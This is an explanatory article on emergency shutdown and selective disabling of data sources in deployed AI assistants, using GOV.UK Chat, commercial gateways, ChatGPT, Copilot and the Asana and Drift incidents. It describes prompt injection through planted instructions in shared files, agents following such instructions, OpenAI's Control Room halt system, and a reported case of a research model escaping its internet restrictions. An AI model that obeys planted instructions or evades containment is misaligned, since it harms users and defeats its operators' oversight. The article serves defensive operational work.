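# Emergency shutdown and selective disabling of data sources in deployed AI assistants

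## What can be switched off in a deployed AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions or carries out tasks in ordinary language. It uses a language model, which is software that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Companies and public bodies that deploy an assistant usually connect it to their own data sources, meaning any stores or applications it can read from, such as policy documents, mailboxes, customer databases or web pages. Any of these can cause problems. For example, a member of staff might upload a file with patients' names in it, a price list might go out of date, or an attacker might hide instructions in a shared document, which the model then follows as if they had come from the user.

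An operator that discovers a fault can stop all answers and actions for all users (a full shutdown) or switch off only the faulty part (selective disabling). Both need preparation. A kill switch is a control that engineers have built in advance and can use without releasing new code. The term covers a switch for one database as well as one for the whole assistant.

The term "kill switch" also appears in debates and bills about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, where it means a way for a developer or a government to halt the model itself or the data centres that run it. An operator's switch controls only the operator's own use of the model. If the British government turned off its assistant, the Claude model behind it would keep working for every other customer of Anthropic, the company that makes it. The operator also depends on its suppliers, because the assistant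 could not generate answers if Anthropic or the cloud host withdrew the model.

### GOV.UK Chat

That assistant, GOV.UK Chat, is a good example because the government has published an unusual amount about how it works. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built it to answer questions on topics such as tax, benefits and driving from official guidance. When the government published Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record for the tool, in October 2025, access was limited to a four-week test with at most 2,000 users.

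The Government Digital Service (GDS) opened GOV.UK Chat to everyone with the GOV.UK phone app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and launched it officially on 14 May. Between those dates, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions, according to *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (GDS, 2026). The app had 563,000 registered users in May, according to *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026). In August, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (GDS, 2026) still called the assistant "experimental".

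### The path of one question

Suppose a parent types "How can I apply for free childcare?" into the app. The app is the user interface, and it passes the question through a proxy (a relay server) to GOV.UK Chat's API, which receives requests from other software. Government Digital Service's *Support GOV.UK Chat* also mentions a web interface where government departments test the assistant.

Many operators put a gateway at this point, which is a software layer that every request to the assistant must pass through. Ideally, the assistant's own calls to models, tools and data pass through it too. In GOV.UK Chat, the proxy and the API are the closest equivalents.

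The first check is a crude, fast search for patterns such as sixteen digits in a row or an @ sign in the middle of a word. If the software finds a card number, phone number or email address, it rejects the question and tells the user. Otherwise, it saves the question in a database to be answered. Two further checks use the language model. One looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the model into producing something outside its purpose. The other sorts questions by type, so that greetings and requests for personal advice are handled differently from real questions about guidance.

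Next, GOV.UK Chat searches a store of documents, and its language model answers from what the search finds. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The documents are divided into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as units. A separate embedding model converts each chunk into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search structure built on these numbers is called a vector index. The system converts the parent's question in the same way and fetches the chunks with the nearest numbers, so a page can match even if it never uses the words "free childcare". GOV.UK Chat then reorders the results. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes weights by document type that move current and relevant pages up the list.

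At this point, a workplace assistant would often also call connectors, the software links through which it reaches data sources or tools. A connector is often a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such links. Unlike an index, which holds copies made beforehand, a connector can query the live application when a user asks a question. Some connectors also let the assistant act, for instance by sending an email. TechTarget's *What businesses really need from an AI off switch* reports that Google's Gemini assistant gained default access to each user's Gmail, Drive, Chat and Calendar when Google rolled out Workspace Intelligence in April 2026. GOV.UK Chat has no such connectors, and the Government Digital Service (GDS) states in *GOV.UK Chat: privacy notice* that it cannot access external websites, other departments' online services or anything people have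 entered in, for example, a passport application. This may change, as GDS is experimenting with AI that completes tasks for people.

The software now sends the question and the retrieved chunks to the language model, with instructions to answer only from GOV.UK guidance. The October 2025 record lists the model as Claude Sonnet 4, running on Amazon's Bedrock service in a cloud account that the Government Digital Service (GDS) controls. Another call to the language model then checks the draft answer. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* gives personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples of what this check should catch. If the answer passes, it is sent to the parent's phone with links to the pages it is based on. The whole process took 10.7 seconds on average and the answers were 90% accurate, according to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

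### How the index fills up

All of this depends on an index that other software keeps filling in the background. GOV.UK has over 700,000 pages. GDS filters out the types of document that are likely to contain personal data or that suit a chatbot badly, which left about 100,000 pages in October 2025. Split at their headings, those pages made roughly 700,000 chunks, or 36.9 gigabytes. (That the number of chunks matches the number of pages on the whole site is a coincidence.)

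Whenever a department publishes or updates a page, the publishing system puts a copy on a message queue, which holds it until a separate process collects it. Government Digital Service's *Message Queue consumption* describes how that process splits the page into chunks, computes embeddings for the new or altered ones and updates the index. Government Digital Service's *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024) explains that the team preferred the queue because changes arrive "near instantly", while a daily import could be days behind. In an emergency, both corrected and bad pages therefore reach the assistant quickly.

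Some of the October 2025 figures have probably changed. At the launch in May 2026, the government cited 80,000 pages. The index may not have shrunk, because Trendall gives 80,000 as the number of guidance pages on the site, which may be a different count. The Government Digital Service (GDS) had also added travel advice to the live index by December 2025. The model may have changed too. In March 2026, GDS wrote only that it was using Claude models on Bedrock and had built the system so that it could move to new ones. The public can still use the assistant only through the phone app, with tests on the GOV.UK website planned for later in 2026.

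### Eight levels at which to stop something

Each stage of this path offers a place to cut. From the widest to the narrowest:

| Level | What stops | A fault that calls for it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole service | All answers and actions, for everyone | Private data appears in answers and nobody yet knows where it comes from |
| Access channel | One way in, such as a phone app | An app update shows people each other's conversations |
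| User group | Access for certain accounts | An attacker has stolen the passwords of one contractor's staff |
| Model | Calls to one model or version | A new version keeps ignoring the instruction to answer from the retrieved text |
| Tool | One kind of action | The assistant sends emails to the wrong people |
| Data source | Reading from one store or application | An attacker has broken into a shared mailbox and planted instructions there |
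| Document | Retrieval of one file or page | A page contains somebody's home address |
| Chunk | Retrieval of one passage | One section of a long guide gives last year's income limit |

GOV.UK Chat has controls at several of these levels. Government Digital Service's *Turning GOV.UK Chat off* explains that administrators can close the API and the web interface independently. The system has only one data source in the usual sense, but Government Digital Service's *Which GOV.UK Content is used in Chat Search?* describes a configuration file that determines which types of document go into the index, which comes close to a switch for each source. For a single page, Government Digital Service's *Excluding content from the index* describes a list of banned pages and a command that deletes every chunk belonging to them. That command removes too much if only one passage is bad. In that case, the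 practical remedy is for the department to correct the page, after which the queue process replaces the changed chunks.

Switching off the language model can disable more than answer generation. In GOV.UK Chat, the model also screens for jailbreaks, sorts questions and checks answers, so switching it off without a substitute ready amounts to a full shutdown. Replacing the embedding model is harder still. Embeddings from different models can't be meaningfully compared, so changing the model means recomputing them for all of the roughly 700,000 chunks.

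Some products divide up differently. *Conversation Settings*, documentation from the chatbot vendor AdmitHub, describes a switch that stops automatic answers from the knowledge base but lets human staff keep chatting with users.

Disabling the wrong part of an assistant can have no effect or cause harm. Shortly after the GOV.UK chatbot launched in May, *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) relayed a report in The Times that the tax expert Dan Neidle had received misleading answers about eligibility thresholds for tax-free childcare and about capital gains tax. If the model garbled correct guidance, withdrawing the page would remove the correct information without fixing the fault. If the guidance was wrong, a different model would repeat the error.

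### Why the gateway, and what gets round it

Most of the wider cuts in the table require accepting or refusing requests in transit, and a gateway is the obvious place to do this. Each request that reaches it carries the facts a rule needs, such as which account sent it and through which channel. If calls to models and connectors also go through the gateway, a rule can depend on which model or connector the assistant is about to use. An administrator can then change one setting instead of altering the phone app, the website and every connector separately, and the gateway's log records what got through.

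But a gateway can block only what passes through it. In GOV.UK Chat, the process that updates the index gets its messages directly from the publishing system, not through the API, so it keeps adding pages after the API is closed to questions. If a page containing a home address were published during the shutdown, the filter could miss it, and the page would be in the index when service resumed.

A gateway that can only allow or refuse a whole search cannot block a single document or chunk, because a search returns several chunks together. The gateway would have to inspect and edit the results. It is usually simpler to remove the document or chunk from the index.

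Customers who buy software from a vendor may have no gateway in the path. Gemini presumably reads a user's Gmail within Google's systems, where the customer has only the settings that Google provides. TechTarget found in Google's documentation that switching off a single data source can take up to 48 hours to have full effect. Hiding an AI feature from users may not stop the processing behind it. Justin Henkel, the security chief of the software company SolarWinds, advises customers to verify that data has stopped flowing to the model or to any third party.

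### Containment, eradication and recovery

Even a switch that works perfectly provides only containment, which stops further harm. People who handle computer-security incidents distinguish this from the later work of eradication, which removes the cause, and recovery, which restores normal service.

For the page with the home address, containment means keeping it out of answers. If nobody yet knows how many pages have the same problem, containment may mean shutting down the whole service for a while. The operator will often want to quarantine the content, making it unavailable to the assistant but keeping it for investigation, because deleting it immediately can destroy the evidence of how it got in.

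Eradication takes longer because the department has to remove the address from the page, and GDS has to clear the old chunks and find out why the filter let the page in. GDS also stores questions and answers for 12 months, so an answer that gave out the address stays in that database after the chunk has gone. Deleting a chunk from the live index would not remove it from the frozen copy of the index that GDS has kept from December 2025, which developers use for testing.

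To recover, the team would index the corrected page, ask the assistant the questions that had exposed the fault, and reopen whatever they had closed. If GDS reopened the service before repairing the filter, the next page containing an address would get through it too.

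## How does a gateway stop the whole assistant, and how fast?

A full shutdown starts when an authorised person changes a stored setting, for example from "on" to "off". The gateway checks this setting before it accepts a request, and it already has the code to refuse requests when the setting is "off".

Without such a setting, engineers would have to change the assistant's code, test the change and install the new version on every server, which might take anywhere from minutes to hours. Code written in a hurry can also contain new mistakes, and the release may include other people's unfinished work. With a setting, engineers can test the "off" behaviour in advance, a manager who can't program can turn the assistant off at any hour, and turning it back on is just as easy.

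### GOV.UK Chat's off switch

The Government Digital Service publishes instructions for turning off GOV.UK Chat and last updated them in February 2026. An administrator opens the settings page, clicks "Edit" next to either API access or web access, chooses to switch it off, types a comment to record the reason and submits the form. The disabled interface then returns 503, the standard web code for "service unavailable", to every request. If the change could affect users, the administrator should also post a message in the team's Slack channel.

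This requires two permissions, one to open the administrators' site and another to change its settings. A developer who lacks them has to find a "super admin" to grant them. In an emergency, that search could easily take longer than the rest of the procedure, so it makes sense to grant them beforehand.

The phone app depends on the API, so closing the API stops the public service. Departments testing the assistant through the web interface could keep using it until somebody closed the interface too. GDS also runs separate copies of the system for development and testing, each with its own settings page. If a page with a home address had got into one of those copies, staff could still see the address in that copy's answers.

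The instructions don't cover how long the change takes to work or what happens to answers already being prepared. GOV.UK Chat saves each question in a database before answering it, so the model may well finish some answers after the API has closed. If the app has to request finished answers from the API, the 503 would stop users from receiving them, but copies would remain in the database.

### How the servers learn of the change

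A busy assistant usually runs on many gateway servers, and each must receive the new setting. With polling, every server reads the current value from the settings store at regular intervals, such as every 30 seconds. A server that misses one check keeps accepting requests until the next. With push, the store sends the new value to all the servers over connections that they keep open, which can take less than a second. But a server whose connection has silently broken never receives the new value, so engineers often add infrequent polling as a backup.

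Servers can also look up the setting for every request. This removes the delay, but it slows each request slightly, and the store must handle every look-up. To reduce that load, a server may cache the setting, keeping a temporary local copy. The delay then returns, because the server uses the old value until the copy expires.

OpenAI's system for halting research jobs has a delay of this kind. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's safeguards from training to release. One is a central system that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. Monitoring software sends Control Room the ID of a suspect job. When that job next requests model output, the engine that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission,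 and refuses if it doesn't. The refusal can take up to 35 seconds because the engine caches these permissions. OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero.

Because the check is in the engine, the halt doesn't depend on whether the researcher who started the job wrote a way to stop it. An operator could get the same benefit by putting the check in its gateway, but it couldn't use Control Room itself, which covers OpenAI's own research jobs. OpenAI's public models run on a more centralised system with separate shutdown procedures.

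### Two commercial switches

MintMCP sells a gateway that sits between AI assistants and their connectors. Its *Operational controls* describes a single switch, in the "Danger zone" of the settings page, that blocks all of an organisation's traffic through the gateway, both from people and from agents that log in with their own accounts. MintMCP states that the block takes effect immediately, with no grace period, so an assistant in the middle of a session gets an error the next time it tries to use a tool. The company doesn't explain how this works, but the gateway could do it by checking the setting on every request. A tool call already running when the administrator uses the switch may still finish.

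MintMCP leaves some paths open on purpose. Administrators can still log in, read the logs and reconfigure the gateway, because they need to find the cause and turn the traffic back on. The Admin MCP, a server that lets administrators manage the gateway from an AI assistant, also keeps working because it uses a different route. But if the emergency began with the theft of an administrator's account, the thief could still restart connectors, change their settings or perhaps turn the traffic back on, so the operator would have to suspend that account separately.

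The switch also stops less than a full shutdown would, because it blocks only calls to tools and data. If an assistant reached its model without going through the gateway, people could keep chatting with it, and it could still answer from anything it had read earlier in the conversation, including a leaked document.

EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that a switch from the security company CrowdStrike cuts the other connection, using a gateway to block an agent's access to its models. Without its model, an agent can't choose its next action. However, a program it has already started on a laptop would keep running, and the gateway presumably couldn't block a model installed on the laptop itself. Stopping either one takes a control on the device, called an endpoint control. CrowdStrike was still developing its endpoint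 controls in November 2026, along with controls for cloud systems, user identities, apps and browsers.

CrowdStrike's customers currently choose which models and providers to cut off. CrowdStrike's *secure your ai* lists a switch for each type of agent as "coming soon". Until that switch is available, a company that uses the gateway to stop one type of agent probably has to cut off every other agent that reaches the same model through it.

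### Answers and tasks already under way

Refusing new requests does not stop answers the model is already writing. The operator can let these finish or cut them off. Letting them finish is easier, and it is good enough if the fault is, say, wrong opening hours. If the assistant is giving out patients' names, cutting the answers off is better. Even then, users may already have read the beginning, because many assistants display text as the model writes it.

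GOV.UK Chat checks the whole draft of an answer before sending it. Software designed this way could also check the off switch again just before sending and, if the switch had been used, hold back every answer still in preparation.

Agents' tasks are harder to stop because an agent can work through many steps without a new request from the user. For example, a user may ask an agent in the morning to do something at midnight. A gateway that checks only users' requests won't stop that task at midnight. If the agent's own calls to models and tools also pass through the gateway, the task will fail at its next step.

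The operator should still cancel queued and scheduled tasks, because many queue systems automatically retry failed tasks. MintMCP notes that most client programs reconnect by themselves once traffic resumes, which helps ordinary users. But an agent that was following an attacker's hidden instructions might reconnect too and continue. The operator also needs a list of tasks that stopped halfway. For example, an agent that had paid an invoice but hadn't yet recorded the payment might pay it again after the restart.

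The last step is to revoke credentials, the keys and tokens that give the assistant access to other systems. An operator can also do this for a single connector. Revocation matters most when the assistant can reach a model or a database without going through the gateway. It can also be slow, because many systems accept a token until it expires, often about an hour after it is issued, without checking whether it has been revoked. If an organisation replaces a shared token in an external secrets store, MintMCP's gateway takes around five minutes to pick up the new one and may keep using the old one until then. The operator should therefore also make sure that the old token no longer works.

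### Exposure time

The time for which a fault can keep doing harm has four parts:

**exposure time = detection + decision + propagation + completion**

Detection lasts from the first harmful answer until a person or monitoring software notices the problem. Decision lasts until an authorised person activates the shutdown. Propagation lasts until every server has received the change, and completion lasts until the last running answer or task has ended.

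Suppose an assistant gets 50 requests a second, spread evenly over its servers. The servers poll every 30 seconds at random offsets, and each answer takes 10 seconds. When the administrator turns the assistant off, a server receives the change after 15 seconds on average, so the assistant admits about 50 × 15 = 750 more requests. Another 50 × 10 = 500 answers are already in progress. If the operator lets everything finish, users get about 1,250 answers after the order to stop, and the last of these could arrive 40 seconds after it.

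The random offsets make the result more predictable. If all the servers polled at the same moment, the average would still be 750, but the number in any one emergency could be anywhere from 0 to 1,500.

Faster propagation helps only up to a point:

| How servers learn of the change | Admitted after the switch | Already running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling every 30 seconds | 750 | 500 | 1,250 |
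| Polling every 5 seconds | 125 | 500 | 625 |
| Push that takes 1 second | 50 | 500 | 550 |

With push, nearly all of the answers delivered after the switch were already running when it was flipped, so the operator could reduce their number further only by cutting those off. Cutting off running answers would also help with slow polling. If each server did this as soon as it learned of the change, the system that polls every 30 seconds would deliver about 750 complete answers after the switch instead of 1,250. The other 500 users would get a partial answer or none.

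These delays are short compared with the time people take to notice a problem and act on it. Suppose staff need 20 minutes to notice that the assistant is giving out home addresses and another 10 to decide to shut it down. The assistant receives 90,000 requests in that half hour. If one answer in a thousand contains an address, about 90 addresses get out before the shutdown begins and one or two while it propagates. Instant propagation would prevent only those last one or two.

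An incident at OpenAI shows the same imbalance. On 20 September 2026, a research model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and somebody halted the run by hand about two and a half hours later. A delay of 35 seconds is about a third of one percent of the whole episode, which lasted up to 168 minutes.

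An operator can shorten the decision by agreeing in advance what happens if nobody decides. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a process if its teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert was a false alarm. With that rule and a working 35-second halt, the September run would have ended within about 46 minutes. Thirty minutes would be a long limit for a public assistant that receives 50 requests a second, since another 90,000 requests would get through.

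### If the servers can't reach the settings store

Engineers have to decide in advance what the gateway does if the store that holds the setting breaks down or a network fault cuts the servers off from it. A gateway that fails open keeps accepting requests, and one that fails closed refuses them all.

Failing open keeps the assistant running through an ordinary technical fault, but the operator has no working switch until the fault is over. An attacker could therefore disable the switch by blocking the connection to the store. Failing closed prevents this, but every breakdown of the store then stops the assistant too.

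OpenAI chose to fail closed. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone turns it off or tampers with it, the engine refuses requests from the research jobs that Control Room covers until the system is back. This mainly delays OpenAI's own researchers. If a public assistant failed closed, its users would lose access, and how much that matters depends on the assistant. People who couldn't use GOV.UK Chat could still read the same guidance on the website. But an assistant that answers only from public guidance also has less reason to fail closed, because it can do less damage than one that reads medical records or makes payments. An operator can also let answers continue during a fault in the store while stopping payments and emails.

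Another compromise is for each server to keep using the last value it received for, say, five minutes, and then fail closed. Short faults then don't interrupt service. In the worst case, the administrator switches the assistant off just after the connection breaks, and at 50 requests a second the assistant accepts 15,000 more. If the last value was "off", the server should keep it for as long as the fault lasts, so that the fault doesn't turn the assistant back on. A newly started server has no last value, so restarting the servers during a fault could undo the shutdown unless engineers set the starting value to "off".

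### What users see

A bare 503 code is useful to other software, but it doesn't help a parent who wants to know about childcare. The operator can prepare a fallback page with a notice that the assistant is unavailable and either a link to the ordinary search page or a telephone number. The page should be fixed and stored in the app or on a separate server, so that it doesn't depend on the system that was shut down. A clear message also discourages people from resending the same question.

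Programs that call the assistant still need the error code. If the gateway sent them the fallback page with the usual success code, a program might store the apology as the answer. To avoid this, the API returns an error, and the app shows the fallback page when it receives one. The choice of error code also affects whether a program retries. A 503 indicates a temporary problem, so a program may reasonably try again later. For agents that use ordinary web requests, MintMCP's gateway returns 403 ("forbidden") with the message "Gateway calls are currently disabled for this organization." A well-written program would stop on receiving this and wait for a person.

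## How is one data source cut off while the assistant keeps running?

Suppose an attacker has planted instructions in a company's shared file library, and nobody yet knows which files contain them. The company's assistant also answers questions from product manuals and a customer database, so the operator wants to cut off its access to the library without shutting it down completely. One switch is often not enough, because an assistant can usually read the same source in several ways.

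### Five places to cut

Before the model answers a question, the software gives it a list of the tools it can use, each with a name and short description. If an administrator takes the tool for one data source off this list, the model will normally stop calling it, but the connector behind the tool keeps running and its credentials still work.

To open a file, a model writes a request, known as a tool call, that other software carries out. If the call passes through a gateway, a rule there can block every call to the library's connector, whichever user or agent it comes from. The rule doesn't affect calls that bypass the gateway or copies of the files that the assistant keeps elsewhere.

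Those copies are often in a vector index. If every chunk is labelled with its source, the search can exclude chunks labelled "file library". These stay in the index, so the operator can reverse the quarantine by removing that condition from the search. The software should apply the condition while it looks for matches. If it picks the ten nearest chunks first and then discards seven from the library, the model gets only three, even if the index holds other useful ones. Excluding the label doesn't cut off the live connector.

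When a call reaches the library, the library checks the connector's credentials. Many connectors use OAuth, a standard that lets an application read people's data without knowing their passwords. The application holds a short-lived access token and a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens. An administrator has to revoke both, because a connector that lost only its access token would fetch another. Revocation also stops a thief from using a stolen token on another computer, although some systems accept a revoked access token until it expires. Revocation doesn't delete copies of data already retrieved, and users may have to log in again before the connector works again.

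The last option is to stop the background job that copies new content into the index. This keeps new files out, but everything already copied stays searchable. It also keeps out corrections, so if staff delete an infected file from the library, its chunks stay in the index. An operator that stops the job should therefore exclude the label as well.

### Why hiding a tool is weaker than refusing the call

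Removing the library from the list of tools given to the model doesn't change the software that carries out the model's calls. If that software still runs any call with the right name, the model can still reach the library. It could copy a call from earlier in a long conversation or, in this example, follow attacker instructions that spell out the exact call.

Lists can also go out of date, since a program that fetched its list in the morning may use it all day. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes an option for administrators to refresh a custom MCP connector's tool list, so ChatGPT evidently keeps a stored copy. If the connector's engineers removed a tool from the list, ChatGPT might keep offering it until someone refreshed the copy.

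The gateway refuses a call after the model has chosen it, so the refusal works regardless of why the model made that choice or how old its list was. If the gateway's log shows one agent still trying to open the library an hour after the cut, that agent may be following the planted instructions.

Hiding the tool also helps, because a model that can see it may waste time on calls that always fail.

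### One library, three routes

Suppose the assistant can read the library through a live connector, through an index that a nightly job fills with copies, and through a general search tool that covers all the company's files and has its own index. The connector, the nightly job and the general search each have separate credentials. This is what each cut would do:

| Cut | Live connector | Copied index | General search |
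|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the connector's tool | Mostly closed | Open | Open |
| Refuse calls to the connector | Closed | Open | Open |
| Exclude the library's label from the copied index | Open | Closed | Open |
| Revoke the connector's credentials | Closed | Open | Open |
| Stop the nightly job | Open | Open, but nothing new arrives | Open |

No single row closes all three routes. An administrator who disabled the connector and went home would have left two of them open.

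Disabling the connector may not block access to the library even for questions that used to go through it, because the model may try the general search next and find the same file. If 200 of every 1,000 questions about the library went through the connector, disabling it could therefore solve less than a fifth of the problem.

To cut off the library completely, the operator has to refuse calls to the connector, exclude the label from the copied index and exclude the library from the general search. If the general search cannot exclude a single library, the operator may have to refuse all calls to the search tool, and the assistant then loses everything else it found through that tool.

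### Listing the routes and labelling the chunks

Few people could work all this out during an emergency, so the operator needs an inventory of the routes to each source. It should list the connectors, their credentials, the jobs that make copies, the indexes that hold those copies, and any broader search that includes the source. It should also name a person who can close each route, and the operator should update it whenever somebody adds a connection.

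The inventory should also cover other programs that can use the connected app. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* says software can call the same app from ChatGPT, from the coding agent Codex and through OpenAI's APIs. The inventory should include saved text as well, which is easy to forget. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* warns that disconnecting an app doesn't automatically delete existing chats, saved files or memories, which are notes that ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations. A planted instruction or a leaked salary could remain in any of these.

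Labels let operators exclude one source from an index that mixes several. The copying job should label each chunk when it creates the chunk, using the name of the place the file originally came from. If the general search labelled everything "company search", nobody could use that label to remove the library alone. A summary that draws on two sources needs both labels.

Every chunk needs a label naming its source, because a filter that removes chunks labelled "file library" lets through any chunk with no label. If the library produced 200,000 chunks and 1% had lost their labels, the assistant could still use 2,000 of them. A stricter filter accepts only chunks whose labels are on a list of permitted sources. It also blocks unlabelled chunks from permitted sources, so the assistant may be unable to answer some questions, but in an emergency that is usually better than letting through data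 from the source being cut off.

Each chunk also has to carry its source label before the source needs to be cut off, so that the operator only has to change one condition in the search. Otherwise, the cutoff can be slow, as it can be in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files. SharePoint's Restricted Content Discovery setting hides a site from company-wide search and from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Office 365 for IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* (2025) explains that when an administrator turns the setting on, the system has to update the index entry of every file on the site. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that these updates can form a long queue. For sites with more than 500,000 items, they can take over a week, according to Collab365's *Microsoft adds setting to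 hide SharePoint sites from Copilot and search*.

Microsoft designed Restricted Content Discovery to protect sites while their owners sort out permissions, and it is less suited to emergencies. It leaves the site's own search working. Microsoft added in a 2025 version of its guidance that Copilot could still summarise a document the user already had open. Files the user had recently worked with could also still appear, but Microsoft (2026) announced that it would tighten the rules in late July. The change also hides Copilot's buttons on restricted sites, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026). Turning off the broader SharePoint setting "Allow this site to appear in Search results" blocks the site's own search as well, according to Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search*.

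### Agentforce Coworker

Salesforce offers two ways to withdraw a data source from its assistant, Agentforce Coworker. Salesforce's *Turn Off or Remove a Data Source in Agentforce Coworker* describes a toggle that temporarily hides the source from search results but keeps its configuration, so an administrator can restore it by switching the toggle back. The other option, "Remove from Agentforce Coworker", moves the source's data objects to a row called "Unassigned", which is off by default.

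Neither option deletes the data or the search index. The index keeps using the customer's paid credits until an administrator disables it in a separate tool, Search Manager.

This suits a quarantine, but the word "remove" is misleading, because another application that could search the same index would presumably still find the content. The "Unassigned" row is a catch-all, so an administrator who turned it on for one source might make other removed sources searchable again.

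### The controls in ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot

As of December 2026, a company that uses ChatGPT can disable a connected app for everyone in its workspace. On the Enterprise and Edu plans, it can also limit an app to certain roles. Many apps have separate switches for individual actions, so an administrator could let ChatGPT read files but not change them. An app may be part of a plugin, a bundle that can also contain instructions for particular tasks. If an administrator disables the app, the plugin may stay installed, but ChatGPT blocks anything in it that needs the app.

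For some apps, Enterprise administrators can cut off part of a source. They can block one shared drive in Google Drive, one group of SharePoint sites or one team in Microsoft Teams. In Outlook, they can exclude emails by sensitivity label, but the setting doesn't check the labels inside attached files.

In Google Drive, an explicitly empty list of allowed drives blocks every shared drive, but in Teams, clearing the lists removes the restrictions they imposed. Somebody in a hurry could therefore lift restrictions while trying to cut off access. OpenAI recommends testing one permitted item and one restricted item with fresh requests after each change, which would catch this mistake.

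Workspace agents need a separate check. The rules on when ChatGPT must ask before using an app apply to its conversations, but each workspace agent's builder chooses which app actions the agent can take and when it must ask for approval.

Until recently, ChatGPT, like the file library, could have more than one route to the same source. Administrators could have it copy a source's content into a synced index, alongside the live app. OpenAI warned in the September 2026 version of its guidance that restrictions on live actions might not apply to retrieval from the index, or vice versa. OpenAI announced in its 16 October release notes that it had retired these administrator-managed copies in favour of live apps. This removes one route, although text from a source can still remain in old chats.

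Microsoft 365 Copilot still has both kinds of connection. Synced connectors copy data into its index, while federated connectors fetch it live through MCP. The status page for synced connectors offers a "pause" option, but Microsoft's *Monitor your connections* explains that pausing only stops further copying and that existing data remains searchable. In an emergency, an administrator could easily pause an infected source and wrongly believe that Copilot had stopped reading it.

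Deleting the connection is more thorough but can fail. If the page shows "Delete Failed", the data may still be in the index and the copying may continue, so the administrator has to try again. Microsoft's *Enable external connection for inline results*, a 2025 training exercise, describes a setting that must be on before Copilot can use a connection's content in its answers. Switching this setting off should keep the content out of answers without deleting it.

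Microsoft enables its ready-made live connectors by default. Topedia's *How to disable all Federated Copilot Connectors by default* (2026) describes a command that turned them all off. The change took up to 10 minutes to show in the admin centre and a few hours to reach users, which is slow for an emergency. According to itelio's *Manage Copilot connectors (Global setting) from Agent 365*, Microsoft has since moved this control into the admin centre and plans to retire the command on 25 August 2026. The delay may therefore be different now.

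ChatGPT is simpler to cut off from a source than Copilot, because an administrator no longer has to deal with both a synced index and a live app. A Copilot administrator first has to find out which kind of connector is involved. OpenAI does not specify in its guidance how long a change takes to apply, so its customers should measure that themselves.

### Asana's faulty connector

Sometimes the connector itself is faulty. On 1 May 2025 Asana, which sells project-management software, released an MCP server that let assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot read and manage its customers' projects. A bug in the server could show users information from other organisations. SANS Institute attributes this to incomplete access checks, which might, for example, give a user tasks from another company's account as well as their own.

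Asana found the bug on 4 June, after it had been live for 34 days. In a notice to customers quoted by UpGuard (2025), the company said that it took the server down immediately and then corrected the code, and that the exposure didn't result from a hack. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that roughly 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 paying customers were affected.

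The server stayed offline until 17 June. Because Asana cut access on its own side, every assistant that used the server lost its connection to it, including those of customers who had no gateway. The rest of Asana kept running.

However, customers learned the reason late. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) preserves the public status log, in which Asana described the interruption as "maintenance" on 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June, the same day it notified affected customers. For almost two weeks, an operator would have had no particular reason to check what its assistant had already read, and another company's tasks could have remained in saved chats or summaries. In the notice, Asana told customers to review what they had accessed through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs.

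Asana also reset all connections to the server, so each customer had to reconnect manually. This was less convenient than letting assistants resume automatically, but it gave customers time to investigate before reconnecting. Asana now lets administrators on its top plans block individual MCP clients, so a customer could cut off one assistant and leave another connected.

### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

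A later case that summer shows why an operator may have to revoke credentials. Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, held OAuth tokens for its customers' other systems, including Salesforce. Drift is owned by Salesloft. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, attackers got into the company's code repositories between March and June 2025, then into Drift's cloud environment, where they obtained the tokens.

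Attackers stole data from Salesforce customers from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. They exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and access keys. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations.

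The attackers used the tokens to query Salesforce themselves, so hiding tools from Drift's model or refusing its calls at a gateway would not have stopped them. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. This ended the attackers' access through those tokens, but customers still had to replace any passwords and keys that the attackers had found in the stolen data.

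Salesloft asked its customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce that same day. Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice did not mention the token theft. Reconnecting also gave Drift new tokens to store before outside investigators had examined its systems. Salesloft reported no sign of continuing attacks, but the investigators later dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September.

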